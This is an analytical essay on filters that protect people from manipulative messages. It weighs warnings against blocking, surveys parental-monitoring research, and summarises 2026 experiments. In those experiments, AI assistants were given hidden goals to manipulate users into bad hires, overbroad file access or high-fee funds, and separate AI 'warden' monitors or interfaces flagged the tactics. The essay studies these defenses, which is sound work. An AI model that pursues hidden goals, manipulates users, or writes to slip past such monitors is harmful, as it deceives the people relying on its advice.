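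A filter could check for mistakes by delivering a random sample of the messages it would otherwise block. If it let through one in 20, the woman would receive about 12 extra messages a year, 10 of them honest, and her verdicts would give the maker a rough but unbiased estimate of the error rate. Pooling verdicts from a thousand users would make the estimate quite precise, but people might not want to share private messages. The method is dangerous for someone like the widower, because it could deliver the request for 2,000.

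The sender could also notice a mistake. The RNC detected its missing emails because it wrote to huge numbers of people and tracked how many messages reached the inbox, but the sister is writing to only one person. If the filter blocks her message and she hears nothing, she will probably conclude that the woman has read it and does not care. Her next message may be angrier, and a filter that misclassifies anger as manipulation would be more likely to block that one too. Notifying senders when a message is blocked would prevent this misunderstanding, but the suitor would also learn that he needs to rephrase his request.

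### Why a relative is unlike a bulk sender

Spam filters succeed partly because spam is repetitive. A bulk sender sends the same email to thousands of people, and if a few hundred mark it as spam, the filter can protect the rest. But when a woman's sister writes to her about their father, the message goes only to her, and only once. No other user can label it, and she can label it only after she has read it.

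A spam filter can also identify much spam without understanding the message, by checking whether the sender has proved its identity and whether its domain has a bad reputation. The sister would pass every such check, because she is the woman's sister and writes from her own phone, but her reproach could still be unfair.

Bulk senders also have ways to defend themselves. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* describes pages where they can see their domain's reputation and the share of their emails that people mark as spam. Google publishes rules for them to follow, and large organisations can hire specialists or lawyers when something goes wrong. Private individuals have nothing comparable, and the rules would make little sense for them. If the sister writes 60 messages in two months and the woman marks one as spam after a bad day, the sister's complaint rate is 1.7%, more than five times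 the limit for political campaigns.

Mistaken blocks also differ in how much harm they do. A shop can resend a blocked offer the next day, so a spam filter can use a fairly low threshold for blocking, but a message that a parent is dying may come only once.

The comparison with spam fits the case of the suitor best. If he sends forty widowers the same script, reports from the first few could help a filter protect the others without judging whether any single message was sincere. The reports would help less if he had an AI write to each widower differently, but the filter might still link his requests for money by bank account, since he may not have a separate account for each widower.

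## Warning compared with blocking

The same error by a detector can lead to a warning or a block, but a mistaken warning usually does less harm. If a filter wrongly labels the sister's message a guilt trip, the woman can still read it and disagree. But the widower can also read the suitor's request, ignore the label and pay. In 2026, researchers published several experiments on such warnings in which AI systems did the persuading.

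### An adviser that cannot block

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI model, called a warden, that watches a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. After each message from the assistant, the warden either sends the user a note that the assistant never sees or stays silent. It cannot block or change anything. It has no access to the assistant's private reasoning, so it has to work from the text, as a protective filter would.

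The researchers recruited 120 people online and gave some of them a warden. Each person made four decisions, each after talking to an assistant for 9 to 11 turns. The assistant was honest in two of the four conversations, chosen at random, and had a hidden goal in the other two. The adversarial assistant was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its short instructions were to step in when the assistant used tactics such as false urgency or guilt, or when pressure grew after the user resisted, and not to raise speculative concerns.

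Adversarial assistants got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Honest assistants counted as successful when the user made the choice that suited the task, and the warden reduced their success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

| Decision | What the adversarial assistant wanted | Fall in its success | What the warden did to honest conversations |
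|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points | Fewer good choices |
| What a coding assistant may read | The user's whole home directory | 39 points | Users often offered narrower access |
| Which plan to present to a board | The riskier plan | 38 points | More good choices |
| Which of three funds to invest in | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | Fewer good choices |

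The result for hiring was the weakest and could be due to chance. Hiring was also one of the two decisions in which false alarms did real harm. An honest consultant has to discuss both candidates' weaknesses, and the warden too often treated this as steering. In one conversation it warned that the assistant was introducing "new doubts about your chosen candidate (Jordan) immediately after you expressed a preference". But a good adviser would also raise doubts then, before the choice is final. A warning should depend on whether the doubts are justified, which their timing doesn't show.

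In the investment task, participants' stated goal was to maximise their returns, so an honest assistant recommended the fund with the best expected return. The warden amplified some participants' existing worry about the worst case and presented the assistant's focus on expected returns as possibly manipulative. Anyone who switched to a safer fund as a result moved away from the goal of the task. Under Tarsney's test, a statement is manipulative if it moves people away from choices they would endorse, so the warden's note would arguably count as manipulative.

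A warden for the man whose friend wants him to convert could easily make both mistakes. If the man says he has decided against converting and the friend answers his objection, the exchange fits the description of pressure after resistance.

### Simulations and weaker wardens

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI model took the user's place. These covered 14 scenarios, including one in which a salesperson pushes a charity towards a subscription it doesn't need. In the main comparison, the warden cut the adversaries' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3% and the honest assistants' success rate by 14.8 percentage points.

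The simulated users are a poor guide to how real people react, because they followed the warden's advice far more closely than real people did when facing an adversary. They are more useful for comparing wardens. A warden no more capable than the model it protected reduced the adversaries' success to 13.5%, and one as capable as the adversary reduced it to 10.8%. Most of the protection therefore came from having a warden at all, which is encouraging for filters that have to run on a phone. The result is also better than Christiano's argument would predict, since he thought a defender needed about as much sophistication as the attacker. But the adversaries' instructions did not mention a warden, so the simulations did not test an attacker who writes messages to get past one.

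Adversaries succeeded 23 points less often when the warden's notes could include an explanation and a recommended action than when they could only state that there was a risk. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked fairly well, although several wardens did better. Some of the wardens' benefit may therefore come from general caution, which doesn't require a second model.

### How common manipulation has to be

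A warden is worth having only if people meet enough adversaries to make up for its false alarms. Wachowiak and colleagues do not calculate a break-even point, but their figures are enough for a rough one. Let *q* be the share of conversations that are adversarial. Being manipulated into a bad decision costs the user *H*, and wrongly rejecting honest advice costs *L*. In an average conversation, the warden then saves 0.35*qH* and costs 0.086(1 − *q*)*L*. It breaks even when

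*q* = 0.086*L* / (0.086*L* + 0.35*H*)

The same calculation works for the simulations, with 0.148 in place of 0.086 and 0.223 in place of 0.35.

| Cost of being manipulated, compared with rejecting honest advice | Break-even share, people | Break-even share, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 19.7% | 39.9% |
| 10 times as high | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 50 times as high | 0.5% | 1.3% |

If both mistakes are equally harmful, about one conversation in five has to be adversarial before the warden helps on balance. If being manipulated is ten times as harmful as the other mistake, one in 42 is enough.

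In the invented mailbox, 50 of the 10,000 messages (0.5%) were manipulative. If conversations followed the same pattern, the warden would be worth having only if being manipulated did the woman at least about 49 times as much harm as rejecting an honest message. The threshold is about 6 times for messages from strangers, 4% of which were manipulative, and more than 200 times for messages from people she knows. So even warnings, which are milder than blocks, are much easier to justify for strangers than for people she knows.

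These figures probably overstate how well a warden would work when it watches human senders. All the persuaders in the experiment were AI systems that the participants had just met, so nobody risked a relationship by distrusting them. A woman who distrusts her sister because of a false alarm can lose far more than one good decision. The participants were also young, averaging just under 30, and had not spent ten weeks falling in love with the assistant, so the widower may dismiss a note that they would have heeded. The researchers could count good choices only because each task had one, and nobody can score the woman's decision about visiting her father that way.

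### Naming the tactic

Some warnings show the user what is wrong with the message. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface called DISARM that points out manipulation in a chatbot's replies. After the third reply, the interface shows a notice, which the user cannot skip, that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. A user who clicks on the reply sees the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it may be working and the hidden incentive it may serve.

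The layout was based on interviews with 12 people who tried an early version. They rarely used a permanent side panel that listed every tactic so far, and many found it overwhelming. They preferred short tags with details available on request. A filter that attached a long explanation of manipulation to each of the sister's messages would probably fare no better.

Smith and colleagues then asked 488 people to seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about savings to make high-risk decisions. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller shift. Participants with DISARM also trusted the assistant's intentions much less, though their willingness to act on its advice fell by a smaller amount.

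The flags in this study were far better than a real filter could produce. The assistant had to choose a tactic in a private plan before writing each reply, and DISARM read that plan. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance (a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). Every assistant in the study was manipulative, so the study could not measure the harm from false alarms. The results show that naming a tactic can help once somebody has correctly identified it, which is difficult with the sister.

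People who saw the warnings still continued the conversation without pushing back in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the content of the assistant's advice about six times as often as its motives. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which alerts users to manipulation while reassuring them that it is safe to stay. The widower, for example, might feel safe enough to keep reading the labelled love letters for another ten weeks.

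### Timing and effort

A warning can also come too early or require too much of the user. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics at ten points. A control group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. The other two groups got warnings during the conversation. When a classifier detected a tactic, an animated dog barked and they saw a short prompt to reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

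Only the dismissable prompt made a statistically significant difference, cutting the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, but the share was 63.0% with compulsory replies and about 60% after a briefing. Each group had only 30 people, so this doesn't establish that dismissable prompts are better than compulsory ones, but it gives no reason to make people write a reply before they can read a message. In a choice between two Paris hotels, half the control group picked the one that the chatbot favoured, which had lower ratings and a higher price, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable prompt.

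The prompts helped despite frequent false alarms. Over 28 replies, the classifier raised about four alerts where no tactic was scripted and missed about one scripted tactic, so roughly a third of the alerts people saw were false. That rate is tolerable when a false alert leads, at worst, to an unnecessary second look at a hotel.

### Whether people heed warnings

Researchers pay participants in experiments to read what is on the screen, so field studies are a useful check on the results. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of the malware and phishing warnings to continue to the site, depending on the browser and the type of warning. Security experts had commonly assumed that users ignored such warnings.

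These warnings filled the whole page, and a less intrusive warning may be much less effective. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) describes earlier research in which 79% of participants heeded a warning that interrupted them, compared with 13% for one shown beside the content. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reports a realistic phishing test in which 48.9% of people who opened a deceptive email without a warning clicked its link, compared with 37.2% when the email carried a warning. A label on the suitor's message is more like the email warning than the full-page one, so most of the danger may remain.

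People do not seem to discount warnings from software. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), warnings attributed to an AI tool reduced trust in false social media posts slightly more than those attributed to fact-checkers, the platform or other users.

False alarms are more of a problem. Browsers also warn when they cannot confirm a site's identity, often because an honest site is set up badly. In Akhawe and Felt's study, Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of these warnings. Of those who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, and users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the warnings. Firefox users clicked through 33%. One possible reason for the difference is that Firefox could remember an exception, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Repetition can make people pay less attention even to correct warnings, although earlier research cited by Poonsiriwong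 and colleagues found that varying a warning's appearance slows this.

In the mailbox example, the woman would see about 246 warnings a year, nearly five a week, and four in five would be false. She might soon dismiss them in a second and a half as well.

### Messages without a warning

Warnings also affect the messages that don't carry one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked 1,568 people which news headlines they would consider sharing. With no labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers stamped most of the false headlines "FALSE", people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp, even though the instructions had explained that a headline without a stamp might not have been checked. In a separate experiment on whether people believed headlines, the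 effect was real but very small.

Careful reasoning can also produce this effect. Suppose the widower thinks there is a 10% chance that the suitor is a fraud, and believes that his filter warns about 95% of frauds and 2% of honest people. If the filter reads their conversations and gives no warning, he should lower his estimate to about 0.6%. But if it skips saved contacts, as Google's call detector does, and the suitor is one of them, his estimate should stay at 10%.

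When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE", the boost to unstamped headlines disappeared. A filter can't certify that the suitor is sincere, but it can mark his conversation "not checked". *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a tool that highlights fallacious wording, reports one participant's similar concern that people might assume the unhighlighted text was fine. DISARM's highlighting could mislead people in the same way.

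Blocking, like warning, can lead users to trust the scams a filter misses. A user who knows that the filter removes scams has good reason to trust whatever still arrives.

Warnings can also damage trust in honest messages. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises research in which measures against misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information. After seeing a few labels on her sister's messages, the woman could come to doubt an ordinary one about their father's medicine.

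### When blocking is better

The best reason to block is that some people will ignore every warning. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, the adversary still succeeded in nearly a third of the conversations the warden monitored. The widower is in a worse position than those participants because the suitor can tell him in advance that banks and phones always flag foreign hospitals. Laws that restrict scam victims' payments exist for people in his position.

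The mailbox example shows roughly when blocking is better than warning. The filter flags 47 manipulative messages and 199 honest ones. Suppose it only warns, and the woman correctly rejects three-quarters of the manipulative messages but also wrongly rejects a quarter of the honest ones. Compared with blocking everything flagged, about 12 more manipulative messages succeed, and she keeps about 149 more honest ones. Blocking is then better only if a successful manipulation is more than about 12 times as harmful to her as losing an honest message.

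If she can't tell which warnings are mistaken and rejects three-quarters of all flagged messages, the same 12 manipulative messages succeed, but she keeps only 50 honest ones. The figure then drops from 12 to about 4, the same point at which blocking the flagged messages becomes better than delivering them without a warning. A warning is therefore better than a block only to the extent that the user has information the filter lacks. The woman knows a great deal about her sister, but the widower has never met the suitor and got much of what he thinks he knows about him from the suitor himself.

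A second reason to block is that some content does its harm as soon as the user sees it. A label beside an insult, a threat or a violent picture does little for the mother, since she sees both at once. With false statements, the user may also forget the label. *Processing of veracity cues* reports that readers remembered most of the information marked as false but often forgot the mark, and so believed the information. It suggests stronger signals, such as crossing out or greying out false sentences, although labels of any kind can also weaken people's memory of true information.

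Much of this content needs to be hidden, but it doesn't need to be removed. The filter could put the insults behind a button and still show the mother the pick-up time, and she could open the hidden text if she thought it contained anything important.

Browsers already reserve blocking for the clearest cases. Akhawe and Felt explain that a browser shows an error page users can't bypass when an attack is certain, and a warning they can bypass when there is some chance of a false alarm. Android likewise ends a supposed bank call only when the bank confirms that it isn't calling, but there is no comparable way to check whether someone is guilt-tripping a user.

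### Tools that inform and tools that constrain

Forethought's research note *Design Sketches* (January 2026) gives a reason to prefer warnings even where blocks would prevent more harm. It describes five AI tools, called "angels-on-the-shoulder", that help people make decisions they would endorse by informing them and helping them act as they want to. It contrasts these with similar tools, called "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate people's choices.

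The closest tool to a protective filter is the "guardian angel", which runs alongside a person's email, chats and phone and steps in when they are about to do something they may regret. Depending on the danger, it might do nothing, show a subtle cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning with its reasons. It could also alert a trusted outsider if the user has opted in. None of these responses hides a message. The tool would wait until the widower was about to pay, so he could still enjoy the letters. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) also describes a tool that highlights persuasive but misleading sentences, much as DISARM does.

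Forethought accepts that guardian angels could seem paternalistic and would have to be very reliable before people tolerated them. It suggests presenting them as a way of catching silly mistakes, a description that fits a rushed bank transfer better than a decision about a dying father.

Blocking doesn't always constrain the user, so the distinction between informing and constraining differs from the one between warning and blocking. Another of the five angels is a recommender system that chooses what appears in a person's feed and leaves out nearly everything else. Forethought counts it as empowering because it selects what the user would endorse on reflection. By the same reasoning, a filter that collapses insults at the mother's request carries out her choice, but hiding the sister's messages by default takes a choice away from the woman.

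A warning can also fail to inform. The warden's notes about investment pushed people away from good advice by playing on their fears. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, the dismissable prompts changed what people chose, but participants who saw them reported no more manipulation than the control group did. They may have understood each prompt and then forgotten it, or the prompts may only have made them wary of whatever the chatbot recommended.

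A warning is more likely to inform if it gives the user something to check. To accept a warning that says only "High risk", the widower has to trust the filter over the suitor, but he can confirm "He has asked for money twice and has never agreed to a video call" by scrolling up.

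## What studies of parental monitoring found

The experiments on warnings covered only a few conversations each, so they cannot show what happens when someone restricts a person's contacts for years. Parents have long done this by asking where a child is going, setting rules, filtering the home internet and forbidding friendships. Researchers have followed thousands of families to see how this turns out. In almost all the studies, the parents decided how strict to be, so cause and effect are hard to separate, but the results give some idea of when restriction helps and when it backfires.

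### How parents know what they know

For decades, studies reported that teenagers whose parents monitored them closely got into less trouble. But most of these studies measured parents' knowledge rather than their monitoring. As Tilton-Weaver and Marshall recount in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, researchers usually asked teenagers how much their parents really knew about their activities and whereabouts. A father may know that his son is at the skate park because he checked, or because his son told him.

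Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, separated these possibilities. They surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents about three ways in which parents learn about a child's life:

- Disclosure: the child tells them.
- Solicitation: they ask.
- Control: they set rules that oblige the child to keep them informed.

Parents' knowledge came mainly from their children's disclosure. Disclosure also had the closest link to delinquency, which the survey measured as breaking norms and having contact with the police. This was true for boys and girls, in the parents' answers and the children's, and whether or not the child already had behaviour problems. Stattin and Kerr concluded that tracking and surveillance are not the best advice to give parents, and that researchers should find out what makes children willing to talk.

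A parent who reads a child's messages to protect her would learn more about her life, but parents' knowledge may not have been what protected the children in the earlier studies. Those parents may have known more because their children had little to hide or felt able to talk at home.

The Swedish survey also has weaknesses. It collected data at only one point in time, so silence could be a result of delinquency. A boy who has started shoplifting, for example, has good reason to tell his parents less. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall add that Stattin and Kerr were wrong to call their measure voluntary disclosure, because only one of its questions asked about willingness. Later researchers found that other questions measured secret-keeping. Part of the result may be that teenagers who break rules keep quiet about it.

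Supporters of the older view also replied. Brown and Bakken (2010) describe how Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler reanalysed data on US high school students from a study that Kerr and Stattin had criticised. They relabelled the old "monitoring" measure as knowledge and added a measure of how much parents tried to know. Parents who tried harder knew more, and greater parental knowledge was associated with less delinquency and substance use among the students. However, Kiesner, Dishion and colleagues (2009) point out in *Temporal Dynamics Linking Aspects of Parent Monitoring with Early Adolescent Antisocial Behavior* that the reanalysis left out disclosure, which was the point in dispute.

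### Following families over time

In 2010 Kerr, Stattin and Burk published a follow-up that tracked families over time. It came from Kerr's research project *Bortom föräldraskap* (2005), which had five years of data on young people aged 10 to 18 in one Swedish municipality and on their parents. Teenagers who told their parents more became less delinquent, but teenagers whose parents asked more questions or set more rules did not. Delinquent teenagers also told their parents less as time went on.

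Parents' angry outbursts and coldness predicted more delinquency later, and seemed to matter more than how closely parents monitored their children. Kerr also found that parents often reacted to bad behaviour at home by monitoring less and withdrawing emotionally. Parents in the study whose children started drinking tended to decide that drinking was less of a problem than they had thought, although most parents say they would act if it happened.

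Kiesner and colleagues found even fewer effects. They surveyed 303 Italian and French Canadian pupils, aged about 14 on average, twice, a year apart. Parents' questions and rules, and the pupils' disclosure and antisocial behaviour, were all correlated. But after the researchers accounted for each family's starting point, almost none of these measures, including disclosure, predicted change in any other a year later. They suggest that the effects happen in the moment. If a mother asks her son where he is going tonight, she may change what he does tonight, and a survey 12 months later would miss it. Null results over a year are therefore weaker evidence against monitoring than they seem.

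Later research has better supported the link between parents' knowledge and children's behaviour. *A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (2011) reports on 2,941 students surveyed each year from grade 9 to grade 12. Parents' knowledge and their children's behaviour each predicted the other.

In the most recent challenge to the reinterpretation, *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) accept that parents learn most of what they know from their children, but argue that monitoring could still work in other ways. In one example, a parent turns on location tracking and never opens the app. The parent learns nothing, but a teenager who knows that the parent could look may stay away from certain places. A filter might have a similar effect. The beeps from Google's call detector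 could deter some scammers even if the detector never raised an alert.

Aks and colleagues found only three published studies that had tested how much of monitoring's effect is explained by what parents know. Parents' knowledge accounted for 6% to 34% of the effect, and they infer that monitoring produces the rest in some other way. The rest could also come from unmeasured differences between families. The range excludes the largest study, Fletcher's reanalysis of 3,998 high school students, because the effects in it went in opposite directions. When parents knew the same amount, students whose parents tried harder to find out used more drugs and alcohol.

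The best of the three studies, by Lippold and colleagues, followed 780 rural American families. It measured monitoring in the autumn of sixth grade, parents' knowledge the next spring and children's behaviour two years after that. Monitoring predicted less substance use even after allowing for knowledge, but had no clear direct link to delinquency. The children were about 12 when the study began, which may matter because rules on screen use also seem to work better at that age.

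### Worried parents restrict more

Parents often restrict a child because something has already gone wrong. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead a researcher. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers have a 40% risk of serious trouble in the coming year, and the other 800 have a 10% risk. Parents can often tell which teenagers are at higher risk, so they restrict 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. Suppose also that restriction cuts any teenager's risk by a quarter.

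At the end of the year, 17% of the restricted teenagers have been in trouble, compared with 13% of the unrestricted ones. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that restriction backfires, even though it helped every teenager who was restricted.

The opposite bias can make monitoring look more protective than it is. In a 2009 study of Dutch teenagers, Keijsers and colleagues found that parents relaxed their control as delinquency rose and disclosure fell between the ages of 13 and 16. If parents give up on difficult children, the ones they still monitor will be the easy ones.

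Following families over time helps because researchers can compare teenagers who behaved equally well at the start. But no survey captures everything a parent notices, such as the smell of smoke on a jacket or a new friend who drives too fast.

### Feeling controlled and keeping secrets

Restriction could backfire because of how it feels to the child. Kakihara, Tilton-Weaver and colleagues (2010) tested this with data on Swedish teenagers in *The Relationship of Parental Control to Youth Adjustment*. According to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall's summary, rules predicted less norm-breaking later, but also lower self-esteem. Teenagers who were monitored more restrictively increasingly felt overcontrolled, and that feeling predicted more norm-breaking, more depressive symptoms and lower self-esteem.

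An earlier experiment by Kakihara and Tilton-Weaver suggests why. They gave American teenagers short stories about parents, varying how controlling the parents were and over what. The teenagers took strong control as a sign that the parents were intrusive and that the child mattered less to them, and judged it most harshly when it concerned personal matters. The stories were invented, but the researchers set the level of control, so the result cannot come from worried parents being more controlling.

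Teenagers and parents often disagree about which matters are personal. A 15-year-old might accept a filter that blocks strangers who ask for money but resent one that grades her friends' messages, even if both have the same error rate.

The obvious way for children to resist monitoring is to keep secrets. In interviews that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, American teenagers said they told their parents things when they thought the parents had a right to know or when they wanted help. They held things back to avoid punishment and unwanted control. Studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines found that parents who tried to monitor their children sometimes learned nothing. A determined child has even more scope to evade a filter, because she can move the conversation to an app it does not cover.

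*The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis of 31 longitudinal studies, found that as teenagers got older, parental control fell by about 0.40 standard deviations and disclosure by 0.15, while secrecy rose by 0.19. The meta-analysis did not test whether control causes secrecy. Because some increase in secrecy is normal at this age, parents who install a filter and then notice their son becoming more private can't tell from that change alone whether the filter is to blame or whether he is in trouble.

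### Home internet filters

Unlike a parent's questions, an internet filter does not depend on the child's willingness to talk. *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash, 2017) examined 1,030 interviews in British homes, half with 12- to 15-year-olds and half with their caregivers. Among the 515 caregivers, 115 said they used the content filter from their broadband provider, 277 said they did not, and 123 did not know.

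The interviewers asked the adolescents about seven bad experiences in the past year, including seeing something sexual that made them uncomfortable, being cheated out of money, and feeling pressed to send photos or personal information. About one in seven reported at least one. Adolescents with filters were no less likely to report any of the seven, and they were more likely to report pressure to share. Knowing how to switch the filter off made no detectable difference.

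Przybylski and Nash call this convincing evidence that the filters did not work, which is too strong for some of the seven results. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They required a value of at least 3 in favour of "no benefit" to count a result as support, and the values ranged from 1.4 to 12.3. Only 71 adolescents had reported any bad experience, so the data could show little about the rarer kinds.

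Another reason to expect little effect is that a broadband filter blocks websites, while several of the seven experiences begin with a person, such as a stranger making contact or someone demanding a photo. The study is therefore a poor test of software that reads messages.

Their next paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), tested filters on sexual material, which they are built to block. Its first part used a 2010 survey of children aged 11 to 16 in 25 countries, nearly all European, with usable answers from 13,176 children and their caregivers.

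Przybylski and Nash used a measure from medicine, the number needed to treat, to judge whether the filters were worth having. It is the number of patients who must take a treatment for one more to benefit than would have without it, and it equals 1 divided by the drop in risk. In homes without a filter, 23.2% of the children had seen some kind of sexual image in the past year, compared with 16.5% in homes with one. The drop is 6.7 percentage points, and 1/0.067 is about 15, so about 15 households would have to use a filter to spare one child from seeing such an image.

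The table gives the figures for each type of image. The last column adds the number that a perfect filter would have needed.

| Images or video of | Saw it, no filter | Saw it, filter | Households per child spared | With a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 6 |
| Intimate body parts | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 8 |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 8 |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 27 |
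| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 4 |

Przybylski and Nash had decided that a filter would be practically useful only if fewer than 10 households had to use it to protect one child. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography, new research finds* (2018) publicised a range of 17 to 77. But this number depends on how common the harm is as well as on how good the filter is. Even a perfect filter would have failed the test for violent pornography, because so few children saw any. In relative terms, children with filters were about 35% less likely to have seen it, which sounds much better than one child protected for every 77 households.

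The filters probably did not cause all of the 6.7-point difference in exposure to sexual material between homes with and without them. Parents of 11-year-olds used filters about twice as often as parents of 16-year-olds, and 11-year-olds saw far less sexual material anyway. If the age groups were equally large, age alone would produce a gap of about 3 points, nearly half of the difference observed.

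The second part of the paper was a stricter test. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their caregivers. The age range was so narrow that age could not explain much. This time filters showed no benefit, as 39% of the teenagers had seen sexual images in the past six months whether or not their home had a filter. Exposure to violent pornography was more common in homes with filters (14%) than in homes without them (7%).

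A filter is unlikely to make anyone watch violent pornography. Some parents may have switched theirs on after finding out what their child was watching, which could also hide a real benefit for the other types. This explanation is less convincing than usual here because British providers turned filters on by default for new customers, so many parents had not chosen theirs in response to anything. The filters may also have worked at home while the teenagers saw the images elsewhere. In both papers, Przybylski and Nash call for randomised trials, which would settle the matter. Neither paper could count the legitimate pages that the filters blocked by mistake.

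### Forbidden friends

Forbidding a friendship is the closest thing in this research to filtering a contact. *Forbidden Friends as Forbidden Fruit* (Keijsers, Branje and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 497 Dutch adolescents once a year for three years, starting at an average age of 13, as well as both parents and each adolescent's best friend. Including the friends helped because teenagers tend to overestimate how much their friends behave like them.

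Children whose parents reported forbidding friendships later had more contact with delinquent peers. That contact predicted more delinquency, but delinquency did not predict more contact. Parental control in general had no such effect, so a curfew seems safer than a ban on seeing a particular friend.

The title gives one explanation, that a forbidden friend becomes more attractive. But parents may also forbid a friendship because they see their daughter drifting towards a rough crowd, and she may keep drifting whatever they do. Repeated surveys reduce this problem because the analysis takes earlier contact into account, but a parent can still learn something alarming in March that no questionnaire records until the following year.

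Parents who voice disapproval of friends without forbidding them may do no better than parents who forbid them. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report a 2013 study of Swedish adolescents by Tilton-Weaver and colleagues that used social network analysis to separate choosing delinquent friends from copying them. In mid-adolescence, teenagers whose parents voiced disapproval of friends were more likely to befriend a delinquent peer. In late adolescence, disapproval weakened the influence of delinquent friends on teenagers who already broke many rules, but strengthened it on those who broke few.

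Laursen, Kaniušonytė and colleagues followed middle school pupils over time, in a study described by Medical Xpress (2024). When mothers responded to a child's bad behaviour by disapproving of the child's friends, the child lost standing among classmates and the behaviour got worse. This could happen even if the disapproval didn't make the friends more appealing. A boy whose mother has insulted his friends may find that fewer well-behaved classmates want him around, which leaves him with the others. The result is also somewhat harder to explain by parents' worry alone, because the bad behaviour comes first in the sequence. Still, nobody assigned mothers to disapprove, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

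### Where restriction seems to help

The evidence for rules is better when the rules concern screens and the child is young. For *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use*, Geurts, Koning and colleagues (2025) surveyed 315 Dutch young people, averaging 13 years old, four times at six-month intervals. They asked about rules on how long, where and when the adolescents could go online, then looked for signs of addictive use, such as being unable to think of anything but social media.

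Their design deals with reverse causation better than most. They included only adolescents who had at most one such sign at the start, so parents were unlikely to have set the rules in response to a serious problem. Overall, stricter rules made no difference. However, they predicted a lower chance of developing problems below the age of about 12.3 and a higher chance above 15.7. Both results were barely statistically significant, but the overall trend with age was clearer. Involving the adolescent in making the rules did not seem to matter, although many psychologists would expect it to.

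Nagata, Sportsman and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective associations between media parenting practices and adolescent video game use*, studied a much larger sample of 7,407 American adolescents, aged about 13 at the start. They measured gaming one and two years later and adjusted for earlier gaming habits. Each extra point on a four-point scale of how strongly parents limited screen time was associated with 10% lower odds of playing mature-rated games more often, and with about eight minutes less gaming per weekend day. It was not associated with less problematic gaming, the kind that harms schoolwork or feels compulsive. Limits therefore slightly reduced the gaming they directly restricted, but perhaps not the harm that worried parents.

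In *Exploring the Impact of Perceived Parental Oversight on Problematic Smartphone Use*, Ho, Schulz and Chang (2025) surveyed 1,673 Taiwanese 10- to 18-year-olds and found a similar age pattern. Parental restriction was associated with less smartphone addiction at ages 10 to 12, and the link was weaker at later ages. But they surveyed each child only once. Parents may impose more rules on teenagers who already use their phones heavily, which would weaken the link at older ages even if rules still worked.

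In *Parental mediation and the use of social networks*, Sevilla-Fernández, Díaz-López and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies and supported restriction more firmly. They concluded that parents' efforts, especially restrictive ones, reduce the time children spend on social networks and the risks they meet there. However, most of the studies they list collected data at only one point in time. None examined what children gain from social networks, so the review doesn't show what children lose when parents restrict their use. Spam filter makers who count only the spam they stop similarly fail to measure what their users lose.

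Younger children do not always respond better to parental rules. In the 2013 Swedish study, older adolescents whose parents had rules about being kept informed tended to choose less delinquent friends, while younger adolescents with such rules tended to choose more delinquent ones. A 12-year-old may accept her parents' authority over her bedtime long before she accepts it over her friendships. The studies differ too much to prove this, but they give little support to the idea that restriction stops working at a single age.

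### Adults who choose their own filter

The harm from feeling controlled should mostly disappear when users set the filter themselves. If the mother asks an app to hide her former spouse's insults, nobody is overruling her, and she can change her mind later. None of these studies looked at self-imposed restrictions, so they are poor evidence that a self-chosen filter would backfire.

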